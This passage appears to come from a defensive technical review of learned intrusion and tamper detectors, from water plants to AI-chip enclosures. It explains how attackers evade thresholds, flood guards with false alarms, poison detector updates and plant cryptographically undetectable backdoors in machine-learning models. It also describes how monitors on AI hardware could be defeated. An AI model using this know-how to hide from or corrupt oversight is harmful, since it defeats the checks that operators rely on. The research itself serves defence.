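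The radio that monitors the inside of a server case could have a similar weakness. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* considers an attacker who sends a second radio signal into the receiver, equal and opposite to the needle's effect:

reading = reference + drift + needle's effect − attacker's copy of that effect + noise

If the copy is exact, the receiver measures what it would have measured without the needle. Unlike Staat and colleagues, the study assumes a determined attacker could predict the needle's effect by building or simulating a replica of the case. In its tests, the cancellation brought most readings close to those of an untouched case.

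The team calculated this result from their measurements and did not transmit a cancelling signal. They also assumed that the signal would reach the receiver unchanged. A real attacker would have to synchronise with the radio and correct for the path between the two antennas, which demands great precision. If the cancelling wave is the right strength but out of step by an angle φ, the share of the needle's effect that remains is

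2 × sin(φ/2)

If the attacker's wave is 10 degrees out of step, 17% of the disturbance remains. At 60 degrees all of it remains, and beyond that the attacker makes the disturbance larger. A 5 GHz radio wave is 6 cm long, so a 1 cm error in the path length puts it 60 degrees out of step.

The study makes the attacker's task even harder by changing the echoes in secret, random ways. At the best frequencies, the attacker could then hide fewer than 10% of the needle insertions.

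### What makes hiding difficult

In successful demonstrations, the attacker often starts with a good model of the plant, but a real attacker may have to build one. Watching the network shows how the plant normally behaves, but not necessarily how it would respond to an attack. To learn that, the attacker can send small unauthorised commands and record the response, but these commands may trigger the detector.

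*Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) measures this risk with two detectors, including the tank-level detector that Erba and Tippenhauer fooled with constant readings. The attacker starts with a small probe, builds a rough model from the response, and uses that model to hide the effects of the next, larger probe.

The first probe had a strength of 0.5%, and the attacker had no model to help hide it. The detectors caught it in all five trials, with scores 26 and 88 times their thresholds. They missed every hidden probe of 1% or 2% and caught every one of 4% or more. The attacker is therefore most exposed at the beginning, but someone who already has a rough model, perhaps from stolen engineering documents, could skip the unhidden probe.

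Physical processes also limit what an attacker can do. A large tank takes time to overflow, and a pump's output is limited. False readings have to stay believable throughout the attack, and perhaps afterwards. Erba and Tippenhauer found that some attacks left the plant in an abnormal state, which the detector flagged once the forged readings stopped.

### How much damage can remain hidden

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) asked in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm. They began with a detector that monitored the acidity of water in a treatment plant. It caught every attack in their first round of tests, including false sensor readings and a pump that ignored its commands, so an ordinary evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

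One study assumed an attacker who knows the detector's model and threshold and always keeps the score just below the threshold. If the owner lowers the threshold, this attacker makes smaller changes to stay below it. The detection rate is therefore zero by definition, whatever the detector, so it can't be used to compare designs.

Urbina and colleagues therefore compare detectors by two other numbers: the largest change an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. Lowering the threshold usually reduces the possible damage but brings more false alarms. The better detector allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

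By this measure, the linear model that had performed perfectly in the first tests was not good enough. Against it, an attacker needed less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage filters and pipes. The best nonlinear model extended that time to more than five minutes. None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely, but the extra time might allow an operator to notice the problem another way.

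The way a detector uses its residuals also matters. A stateless test looks at each residual separately, so an attacker can stay just below the threshold at every step. A stateful test keeps a running total. One common version, called CUSUM, updates its total S after each residual r:

new S = max(0, old S + |r| − δ)

The allowance δ stops ordinary noise from building up in the running sum S, and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ. An attacker can push S up to τ once without raising an alarm, but after that can add a deviation of only δ at each step.

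The water-tank detector from the earlier proof checks each hour separately and sounds an alarm only when the residual exceeds 3 cm. If its instruments are perfectly accurate, a thief who takes 300 litres an hour causes a residual of exactly 3 cm at each check, so the alarm never sounds and the thief gets 7,200 litres a day.

If the detector also added up the day's residuals, the total would be 72 cm. Measurement errors can explain at most 26 cm of this. The meters can contribute 1 cm an hour, or 24 cm a day, and the gauge only 2 cm a day, because its errors at the intermediate readings cancel out. A daily threshold of 26 cm would therefore cause no false alarms and would limit the same thief to 2,600 litres a day.

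Urbina and colleagues found a similar advantage in an experiment with a real tank. The attacker reported that the water was rising more slowly than it was, so that the controller would close the inlet too late. The tank would overflow if the real level was 30 cm above the reported one when the inlet closed. The team tried 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The stateful test could prevent a spill while averaging 170 minutes between false alarms.

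That is still more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms at that rate. The finding that the stateful test does better is more convincing than the exact figure, because it also held on data from a working water utility and in simulations of a power grid.

An attack on a pump or valve is harder to hide than an attack on a sensor. An attacker who controls a sensor can send exactly the reading that keeps the detector's score below the threshold. An attacker who controls a pump has to predict how the plant will respond, including to unpredictable disturbances, and a wrong prediction may raise the alarm. In the power-grid simulations, a controller that corrected for accumulated errors eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden attack on the equipment, but it did not remove the lasting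 effects of false sensor readings.

Some attackers can hide unlimited damage. Someone who controls all the sensors and all the equipment can report normal readings while driving the plant into any state. Some systems also have internal changes that don't affect their sensors, such as liquid moving between two tanks that sit on one scale.

The measure works best when damage grows gradually, as with stolen water or rising acidity. It works less well when an attack either succeeds or fails, as when an intruder tries to copy a secret key from a server. For a tamper detector, a more useful figure might be the thickest needle an attacker can insert without raising an alarm, or the longest time the needle can stay in place undetected.

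## How an attacker exploits false alarms

An attacker who can't hide an intrusion from the detector may set off false alarms on purpose. The aim may be to exhaust the people who respond, to hide a real alarm among false ones, to get the owner to make the detector less sensitive or switch it off, or to make an automatic tamper response do damage.

Setting off an alarm usually takes less skill than avoiding one. For example, an autoencoder might average the squared residuals of 51 sensors and raise an alarm when the average exceeds 0.001. If the other residuals are close to 0, one false reading triggers the alarm once its residual passes 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't need a model of the plant or any knowledge of the detector. In *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints*, even a weak, unhidden probe pushed two detectors far past their thresholds. Signing the data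 would stop an attacker from forging readings on the network, but the attacker could still cause false alarms by shaking a fence or warming a room.

Researchers have published far more experiments on evading learned sensor detectors than on triggering false alarms in them. The evidence on how false alarms affect a security system comes mostly from hand-written network rules and fence sensors.

### More alarms than guards can check

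Suppose a site's guards can check 20 alarms a day and normally receive 20, all false. A real intrusion adds one more, so guards who choose at random have a 20/21, or 95%, chance of checking it. If the attacker also provokes 180 false alarms that day, the guards can check only 20 of 201, and the chance falls to 10%, even though the detector still raised an alarm for the intrusion.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. In the paper, this rate rises from 5% to 90%.

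Checking alarms in order of arrival would be worse than choosing at random. The attacker could set off 20 alarms in the morning, wait until the guards could check no more, and break in that afternoon with no risk that anyone would check the alarm.

Sorting the alarms helps a great deal, at least at first. Suppose software marks 80% of real alarms and 5% of false ones as urgent, and the guards check the urgent ones first. About 10 of the 200 false alarms are marked urgent, so the guards have time to check all the urgent alarms and a few others. They have an 81% chance of checking the real one.

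The attacker can respond by provoking false alarms that look real. If the 180 provoked alarms are as convincing as real ones, about 144 of them will also count as urgent, and the guards can't check every urgent alarm. Alternatively, the attacker can partly conceal the real intrusion so that its alarm looks as minor as the false ones.

| Situation | Alarms | Chance that guards check the real one |
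|---|---|---|
| No flood, random choice | 21 | 95% |
| Flood, random choice | 201 | 10% |
| Flood, urgent alarms first | 201 | 81% |
| Flood of convincing alarms, urgent first | 201 | 11% |
| Flood, urgent first, real alarm looks minor | 201 | 10% |

Convincing false alarms take more effort and risk to produce. At a fence, someone may have to climb partway up, and a guard might catch them. A sudden increase in alarms is also conspicuous. If a site usually has 20 a day and they occur independently, nearly every day will have between 10 and 30, so an owner who saw 200 would know that something was wrong and that more guards were needed. A patient attacker could try to avoid notice by increasing the number slowly or waiting for a storm.

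Floods of false alarms are harder to notice on computer networks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed four years of alerts, 115 million in all, from one security operations centre (SOC), an office whose analysts watch an organisation's networks. Daily totals varied so widely that an attacker could have added 100,000 alerts on the quietest day without exceeding the busiest day's total.

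An attacker may need only one false alarm. If one guard spends an eight-hour shift making 20 checks, each takes 24 minutes, so a false alarm at the far end of the site leaves the near end unattended for that long.

In 2001, a program called Stick was used to flood Snort with false alarms. Snort is a detector that compares network traffic with hand-written rules describing known attacks, and Stick used the published rules to generate harmless packets that matched them. Snort's developers responded by adding an option to ignore packets outside an established connection. This stopped the easiest forgeries, because setting up a connection normally requires an address that can receive replies. Unlike Snort, a learned detector has no list of rules to read, but an attacker with a copy of the model can search for inputs that trigger it.

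Language models can now make the first check on an alarm, which could remove the limit on how many alarms can be checked on a screen. They can't inspect a fence in person, and they also make errors, which are the subject of *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). If a model regularly dismisses one kind of alarm, an attacker who discovers this doesn't need a flood of false alarms to get a real one ignored.

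### What frequent false alarms do to people

The capacity example assumes that guards check each alarm equally well no matter how many they receive. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully after many false alarms.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers (SOCs) and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the researchers attribute it mostly to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause. For example, one company sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a command that deletes part of a database. Every sale set off a database attack alarm, and the analysts couldn't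 safely turn the rule off.

Only two of the survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the study is mainly about other detectors. The researchers recruited through managers. Interviews also can't measure how many real attacks tired analysts miss. An earlier interview study even found that SOC staff did not consider false alarms a significant problem.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had 51 people, split into two groups, judge whether simulated alarms were real. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86%. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

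Precision may have fallen mainly because more of the alarms were false, rather than because of fatigue. Someone who recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 30% of false ones, working with the same care throughout, has a precision of 73% when half the alarms are false and 30% when 86% are. The extra time matters more here. If the guards in the example slowed down by as much, they would check 14 alarms a day instead of 20, and their chance of checking the real one in the unsorted flood would fall from 10% to 7%. The experiment was a single exercise, so it can't show what months of false alarms would do.

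Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 SOC staff to judge real alarms. The staff decided correctly 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but an analyst who reaches the right answer for the wrong reason may be relying on a superficial feature that an attacker can imitate.

### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They cut through the fences around a building that stores highly enriched uranium and defaced its wall. The site's security budget that year was about $150 million.

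The sensors worked, and according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off but did not promptly send anyone to look. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a movable camera at the area but failed to notice the activists in the picture. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months. When the activists hammered on the wall, officers took them for maintenance workers.

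Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee that squirrels and other animals had caused "a huge number of false alarms" and that the guards had become somewhat "numb" to them. The inquiry is more cautious, quoting a senior official's view that false alarms, together with too much reliance on stopgap measures, may have led to complacency. One such measure was to send an officer to check every alarm, false or not, where the camera was broken.

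The inquiry also blames poor maintenance, confused communications, divided contracts and weak federal oversight, so nobody can say how much the false alarms contributed. Frequent false alarms don't always make guards careless. At the same hearing, a congressman described visiting a nuclear missile site where the crew checked alarms that tumbleweeds set off several times a day.

The false alarms were at least partly avoidable. In *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), a published House Armed Services Committee hearing, the chairman listed "sky-high false- and nuisance-alarm rates" among the problems apparent before the break-in. The deputy energy secretary testified, less than seven weeks after the break-in, that the number of such alarms had since fallen greatly.

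Nothing in the inquiry suggests that the fence sensors were learned detectors, and animals, not the activists, caused the earlier false alarms. Y-12 is therefore evidence about guards who are used to false alarms, not about attackers who deliberately trigger many of them. It also shows that a high detection rate is not enough to make a site secure. An assessment in May 2012 had found a high probability that the site's systems would detect intruders, and they did detect the activists on the night of the break-in.

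### Pressure to loosen the detector

False alarms can also lead an owner to change the detector. The water tank's alarm in the earlier example sounds when the residual exceeds 3 cm, which guarantees detection of any theft above 600 litres in an hour. If an attacker repeatedly makes waves near the gauge that push the residual to 6 cm, the owner may tire of pointless visits and raise the threshold to 6 cm. The alarms then stop, but detection is guaranteed only for thefts above 900 litres in an hour.

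*The Exclusion Ratchet* gives the best measurement of how such changes accumulate. It follows nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. For example, one rule raises an alarm when certain scheduled tasks are deleted or disabled. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus software routinely triggered it, so a maintainer excluded all changes made by machine accounts rather than people.

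Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Adding an exclusion is quick and removes an immediate annoyance, but withdrawing one requires someone to find out why it exists and whether the reason still applies, and no one is specifically responsible for doing that. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique as they did on other rules.

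An exclusion is most dangerous if an attacker can easily meet its condition. Of the exclusions that depend on a file's location or name, 64% would cover a program with no special privileges if the attacker just gave it the right filename.

These figures are approximate because a program identified the exclusions, and a manual check found that about 83% of those it flagged were genuine. The rules are neither learned nor connected to physical sensors, and the study attributes the false alarms to legitimate software rather than attackers. But the owner of a learned detector faces the same choice between tolerating false alarms now and possibly missing an intrusion later. Raising a detector's alarm threshold is even easier than writing an exclusion, and it affects the detection of every kind of intrusion.

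An owner may keep the detector running but disable its automatic response. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection tool detected the thieves' software and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms have made most security operations centres unwilling to let a tool take actions that could disrupt the business.

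### When the response itself does the damage

At Y-12, a false alarm took up some of a guard's time. If an alarm destroys the equipment it protects, a single false alarm can cause a serious loss, and a saboteur may want to trigger one.

Proposals for protecting AI chips raise this problem. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes flexHEG, a system that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips, for instance under an international treaty. A "guarantee processor" would check that each chip's work obeys agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would stop anyone from interfering with the processor.

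The enclosure could be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure records or reveals that someone has opened it, which deters people who need to avoid being caught. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying past use, and probably faster and simpler to build. A tamper-evident enclosure would not deter a government that openly abandons a treaty and breaks into its own chips. Guaranteeing that future use follows the rules requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules.

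Three proposed methods could disable or destroy the chip. Capacitors, which designers could add to existing hardware, could send a destructive voltage through it. Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could make the chip unusable if designers spread thousands or millions of them through it. Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy components on the chip's surface, though this method is more experimental.

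Any of these would make a false alarm expensive, and "infrequent false positives" is one of the proposal's 25 design goals. The proposal gives no number for this goal, but Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra 1–2% in cost might already be a significant burden in typical circumstances. If that means false alarms may destroy at most 1% of chips over a four-year working life, the limit is one false alarm per 400 chip-years, or about one in 13 billion checks for a detector that checks once a second.

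An owner could test for this. By the zero-failure rule, 1,200 chip-years without a false alarm would support the limit with 95% confidence, and a fleet of 10,000 chips would accumulate them in about 44 days. But the result would apply only to the conditions during those 44 days and would not measure how often a saboteur could set off the alarm.

A detector tuned to miss nothing is particularly useful to a saboteur. If it has to respond to a thin needle, it also has to respond to any disturbance that changes the sensor reading in the same way, such as a temperature change, a vibration or a radio signal. Making the detector more sensitive allows a weaker disturbance to destroy the chip. Even if the detector reacted only to real tampering, a saboteur could still destroy the chip by inserting a needle.

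The added danger from false alarms comes from disturbances that work at a distance or affect many chips at once. A saboteur who can reach a single chip with a needle could destroy it with a hammer instead, so exploiting its detector adds little. Disabling the cooling in a data hall, for example, might normally cause an interruption. If every enclosure there mistook the heat for an attack, the same act could destroy all the chips.

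Some features that strengthen an enclosure against intruders also make false alarms more frequent. Petrie and Aarne suggest several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. With ten such sensors, each giving an independent false alarm once in 1,000 years, an enclosure would give one about once in 100 years. A fleet of 10,000 enclosures would lose about 100 a year. Larger enclosures would be quicker to deploy, but if one held all 72 chips in a rack, a single false alarm could destroy them all.

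Tamper-evident enclosures avoid the destruction but bring back the problem of limited capacity. One option is for each chip to regularly send an "all OK" signal and for inspectors to investigate any that stop sending it. An attacker who interrupted a building's network could stop the signals from thousands of chips at once, and the inspectors would not know which enclosures, if any, had been opened.

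### Why a gentler response gives an intruder time

Waiting for confirmation, the obvious precaution, protects the owner much better against noise than against sabotage. Suppose the anti-tamper radio, which takes about a quarter of a second per measurement, needed three suspicious readings in a row before destroying anything. If noise affected each reading independently and caused a false alarm once in a million readings, the chance of three given readings all being false alarms would be one in 10^18. But a saboteur could still trigger the response by keeping up a disturbance for a second, and an intruder would have half a second longer than if the radio acted on the first reading.

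A response to tampering that takes half a second may come too late. Petrie and Aarne contrast active sensors, which respond within milliseconds, with enclosures that derive a secret key from their own physical properties, so that damage to the enclosure destroys the key. Such an enclosure needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which might be too slow to stop some attacks.

A reversible response, such as erasing keys that the owner can restore, makes a false alarm much less harmful. It works well if the owner and the intruder are different people. Under a treaty, however, the owner may be the intruder, and a chip that survives a failed attempt can be attacked again. Erasing software that the chip needs has a similar weakness, because one leaked copy could make every chip usable again. Halak and colleagues put more weight on the opposite danger, that a fixed response to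 every alarm can put a system out of action, and designed their protective box to respond in stages.

The same conflict arises when the power fails. An intruder might disconnect a chip, wait for the enclosure's battery to run down, and then open it without triggering anything. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an earlier memo on the proposal, suggests a circuit that needs power to prevent self-destruction, so that the chip destroys itself when the power runs out. This would stop the attack, but a long power cut, a faulty battery or a shipment delayed at a port could also destroy the chip.

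## How corrupted training data changes the detector

An attacker can also change the detector itself by corrupting the data it learns from. This poisoning can happen before the owner installs the detector or during any later update, and most detectors need updates.

Detectors need updates because a plant's normal behaviour changes. Gauges lose accuracy as they age, water demand varies with the seasons, and a new pump rarely moves water at the same rate as the old one. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites the case of a water plant that changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. Retraining on new data solved the problem.

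People who retrain a detector usually assume that recent readings are normal. If some come from an attacker, the detector may learn to accept an intrusion, or to treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

### Moving the mean a little at a time

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simple detector that keeps the mean of its past readings and raises an alarm when a new reading is further than r from that mean. It includes each accepted reading in the mean.

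Suppose a tank gauge has given n = 1,000 readings with a mean of 50 cm, and r is 10 cm. An attacker who reports 60 cm, right at the limit, moves the mean up by about 0.01 cm. The detector will now accept 60.01 cm, so the attacker reports that next. After i false readings, the mean has moved by

r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n)

To move the mean by r, the attacker needs ln(1 + i/n) = 1, so i is about 1.72n, or 1,720 readings. The mean is then 60 cm, and the detector accepts anything from 50 to 70 cm. It therefore accepts a false reading of 70 cm and raises an alarm for an honest reading of 45 cm, which used to be normal.

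Moving the mean further soon takes a very large number of readings, because each new reading is a smaller part of a growing total. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006). They point out that a detector with such a long memory also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

A detector that forgets can instead use the rule

new mean = old mean + (new reading − old mean) / n

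with n fixed. Each false reading at the limit now moves the mean by r/n, and the movement never slows down.

| Movement of the mean | False readings needed if the detector remembers everything | False readings needed if it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.72n | n |
| 2r | 6.4n | 2n |
| 4r | 54n | 4n |

Discarding a random old reading gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest reading no safer. When they instead discarded the stored reading closest to the new one, the attack still made steady progress on real web traffic, but at roughly half the speed.

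These calculations assume an attacker who knows the detector and its training data, can add readings but not alter stored ones, and supplies every new reading. If the attacker supplies only a share v of them, honest readings pull the mean back. When the mean has moved by D, a false reading pushes it r/n further and an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when vr = (1 − v)D, so the expected movement never exceeds

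r × v / (1 − v)

An attacker who controls 5% of the training data can move the mean by only about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. The attacker would need to control half the data to move it by r. Both figures assume that honest readings stay centred on the original mean and that the detector accepts all of them.

Kloft and Laskov then drop the assumption that the detector accepts every honest reading. The detector now returns to a safe version and pauses its updates if its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit. With a 1% limit, the same attacker can move the mean by about 0.06r. But someone who can provoke false alarms could use the pause to keep the detector out of date.

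The limit helps protect a web server that receives requests from thousands of people. It helps much less with a physical sensor, because an attacker who controls a gauge supplies all of its readings. How far the attacker can move the detector then depends on how long they keep control. At one reading a second, they can move a forgetting detector by r in about 17 minutes if n = 1,000, or in a month if n is a month's worth of readings.

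### Experiments on industrial detectors

Kravchik and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on autoencoders, using the SWaT water-treatment data. Their attacker falsifies one water-level gauge and knows everything about the detector. The attacker might report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the controller lets it overflow. The detector retrains on recent readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker first sends milder versions of the false signal and moves closer to the planned signal after each retraining.

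The team tried to hide seven attacks. When the autoencoder processed two readings at a time, the method hid all seven, six of them after at most three poisoned sequences. With 30 readings at a time, the method hid six, using 5 to 39 poisoned sequences for each. The longer window reduced the detector's ordinary F1 score by only a few per cent.

Lowering the threshold also helped. The team could lower it to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms on this data set. That may not hold in a working plant, because Shi and colleagues found many false alarms on later SWaT readings. Another defence was to run two detectors with different window lengths. On an artificial signal, one attack needed eight poisoned sequences against one detector, five against the other and 62 against both together.

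The success of poisoning depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) made poisoned data for an autoencoder and used it on a different kind of network. The data failed to hide the attack in all 70 settings, although it reduced the residuals by a similar amount. The team also moved from recorded data to a simulated chemical plant, where the controllers react to false readings. The controllers corrected small and medium changes, and large ones triggered an immediate safety shutdown, so it was hard even to find a harmful attack to hide.

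Training data can also become corrupted without careful planning, for instance when someone files a recording of an attack as normal operation. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated this with 11 detectors on SWaT. They enlarged the normal training data by 1% with randomly chosen attack readings. The detector with the best score on clean data, an autoencoder that reads sequences, fell from an F1 of 0.881 to 0.440. A nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to about 0.335.

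Principal component analysis started lower, at 0.813, but lost at most 0.045 in tests with up to 10% corrupted training data. This is probably because it fits a few broad patterns to all the data, so a few bad readings barely change those patterns. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training reading, so five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make an attack look normal.

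These results need some caution because the random split put near-copies in both the training and the test data, a flaw Campos found in network studies. This probably exaggerates the harm if the intruder later uses a new method, though the split is a fair test of an intruder who repeats a recorded one. The study also didn't optimise the corrupted data against each detector, and it cites earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted detectors based on principal component analysis.

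### Backdoors planted by a supplier

A supplier who trains the detector for its owner has much more control over it than someone who falsifies a gauge's readings. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the output when the input contains a secret trigger. The detector works normally on all other inputs, so it does well in ordinary tests.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that no feasible amount of querying will reveal it. The construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The altered model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the supplier wants, and otherwise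 it gives the original model's output.

If one input in 2^128 contains a valid signature, a trillion random tests have a chance of about 3 in 10^27 of finding one. A cleverer search doesn't help, because finding a trigger without the key would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

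The trigger still has to reach the detector. An attacker on the data link could write a signature into the last digits of the readings, but an intruder holding a needle inside a server case cannot set 500 signal strengths that precisely. This makes a physical attack harder but does not rule it out, because error-correcting codes can help a signature survive some noise.

A buyer who can only query the detector therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing. The detector may not have one, and some backdoors may be easier to find.

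Inspecting the weights gives the buyer a better chance of finding the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not disguise the part that checks signatures. The buyer might notice it, but still couldn't produce a trigger without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. These work for certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, and the supplier tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the change would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

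*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and strongly compresses the input. The honest and altered versions are so similar statistically that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the supplier make a large change to any input while barely changing the output. To hide an intrusion this way, the supplier would also need that change to match the intrusion's effect on the sensor readings.

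In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and disguised them with random noise. Their proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has similar noise added, so a buyer who had the original weights could tell that someone had changed them, but not whether the change hid a backdoor.

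A completed proof of local robustness still rules out any backdoor trigger within ε of the given reading. The proof has to cover the arithmetic of the deployed network, since a network can also contain hidden behaviour that appears only in some computing environments. But if honestly trained and backdoored networks are indistinguishable, no fast verifier can routinely prove the honestly trained ones robust against changes as large as the trigger, because those proofs would distinguish them from the backdoored ones.

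In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues used verifiers to look for a simpler kind of backdoor, a small patch with the same pixels in every image. For a traffic-sign network with about 140,000 parameters, the solver took 5,108 seconds to find a working patch. When the method finds no working patch, its proof covers only patches of the chosen size on the chosen test images.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network, adding enough redundancy that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A buyer might find the lack of change suspicious. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, extra training on clean data weakened the backdoor in some networks much more than in others.

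**Training from scratch** removes anything hidden in the supplier's weights if the buyer uses trusted software, data and random numbers. Training a large language model this way would be very expensive, but training an intrusion detector often isn't. In Ozbek and colleagues' study, principal component analysis took 1.5 seconds to train and the sequence autoencoder took 140. A buyer who needs the supplier's expertise or private data can't do this.

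Retraining on poisoned data can bring a backdoor back, but an attacker who can only poison data can't hide a backdoor as well as a supplier can. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can learn the backdoor's secret rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. However, the defender may not have any examples of the trigger.

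### What an update does to earlier evidence

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights, and even a small update can invalidate it. The tiny detector from the earlier hand-worked proof computes

score = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.8)

and raises an alarm above 0.1. The proof showed that it does so for every reading within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.4). Suppose retraining changes 0.8 to 0.95. The reading (0.6, 0.4) now scores 0.25 and still raises an alarm, so a test on that reading passes. But (0.5, 0.5), which the proof covered, now scores 0.05 and raises none.

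If retraining had changed 0.8 only to 0.85, the score would have fallen by at most 0.05. The old proof guaranteed a score of at least 0.2, so the alarm would still be certain without a new proof. The effect of an update is rarely this easy to bound in larger networks.

Test statistics have the same problem. A detector that updates after every reading, once a second, has 86,400 versions a day, and nobody can run 299 intrusion trials on each to support a 99% detection rate. An owner can instead update in batches, or look for a guarantee about the update rule. Kloft and Laskov's limit, for example, applies to every later version as long as its assumptions hold. However, it only limits how far the mean moves and doesn't show how many intrusions the detector catches.

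The simplest precaution is to freeze the model, which stops poisoning through updates and keeps the proofs valid. However, the test results become less relevant as the monitored system changes, so freezing suits a sealed server case better than a water plant. False alarms can also become very frequent. If 78% of normal readings exceed the threshold, as with some of the detectors that Shi and colleagues tested, the alarm sounds for nearly 19 hours a day.

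People reviewing new data before each update can check only a sample, because a plant with 51 sensors produces 4.4 million values a day at one reading a second. If 1% of the readings are corrupt, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but the reviewer also has to recognise it as corrupt. Gradual poisoning makes that difficult, because each false reading is close to what the detector already accepts.

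The total change is easier to notice than any single update. In the tank example, each update moves the mean by at most 0.01 cm, but the current mean is 10 cm away from the original. Someone then has to find out whether the shift came from an aging gauge, a fuller tank or an attacker. Measuring the level by hand once a week would take little effort and would not depend on the gauge.

The owner can also repeat a fixed set of proofs and tests after every update, and keep the old version if the new one fails. In the tiny detector, repeating the proof would expose the failure at (0.5, 0.5). The computing time depends on the properties being checked. Flood and colleagues' rules for network traffic took about eight minutes to verify. The wildfire detector's blur property took roughly 6,200 GPU-hours, so repeating it every week would occupy 37 GPUs full time.

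Recorded intrusions are easy to replay, but they show how the old sensors responded, so the owner needs a full set of new physical trials after replacing a sensor. If the set of tests is fixed, an attacker who knows it can poison the detector only where no proof or test applies. Keeping some of the tests secret and changing them from time to time makes this harder, but requires collecting new recordings.

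## Designs that make a detector easier to trust

Secrecy can protect a measurement as well as a set of tests. An attacker who wants to cancel a needle's effect on the radio signal inside a server case has to know that effect in advance, so a designer can make the effect change in ways the attacker can't predict.

### Randomised radio measurement

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* adds a panel of 64 small reflectors to the radio. Each reflector either leaves the wave it reflects unchanged or inverts it, so the panel has 2^64 settings, about 18 billion billion. For any one setting,

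needle's effect = n₀ + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c₆₄n₆₄

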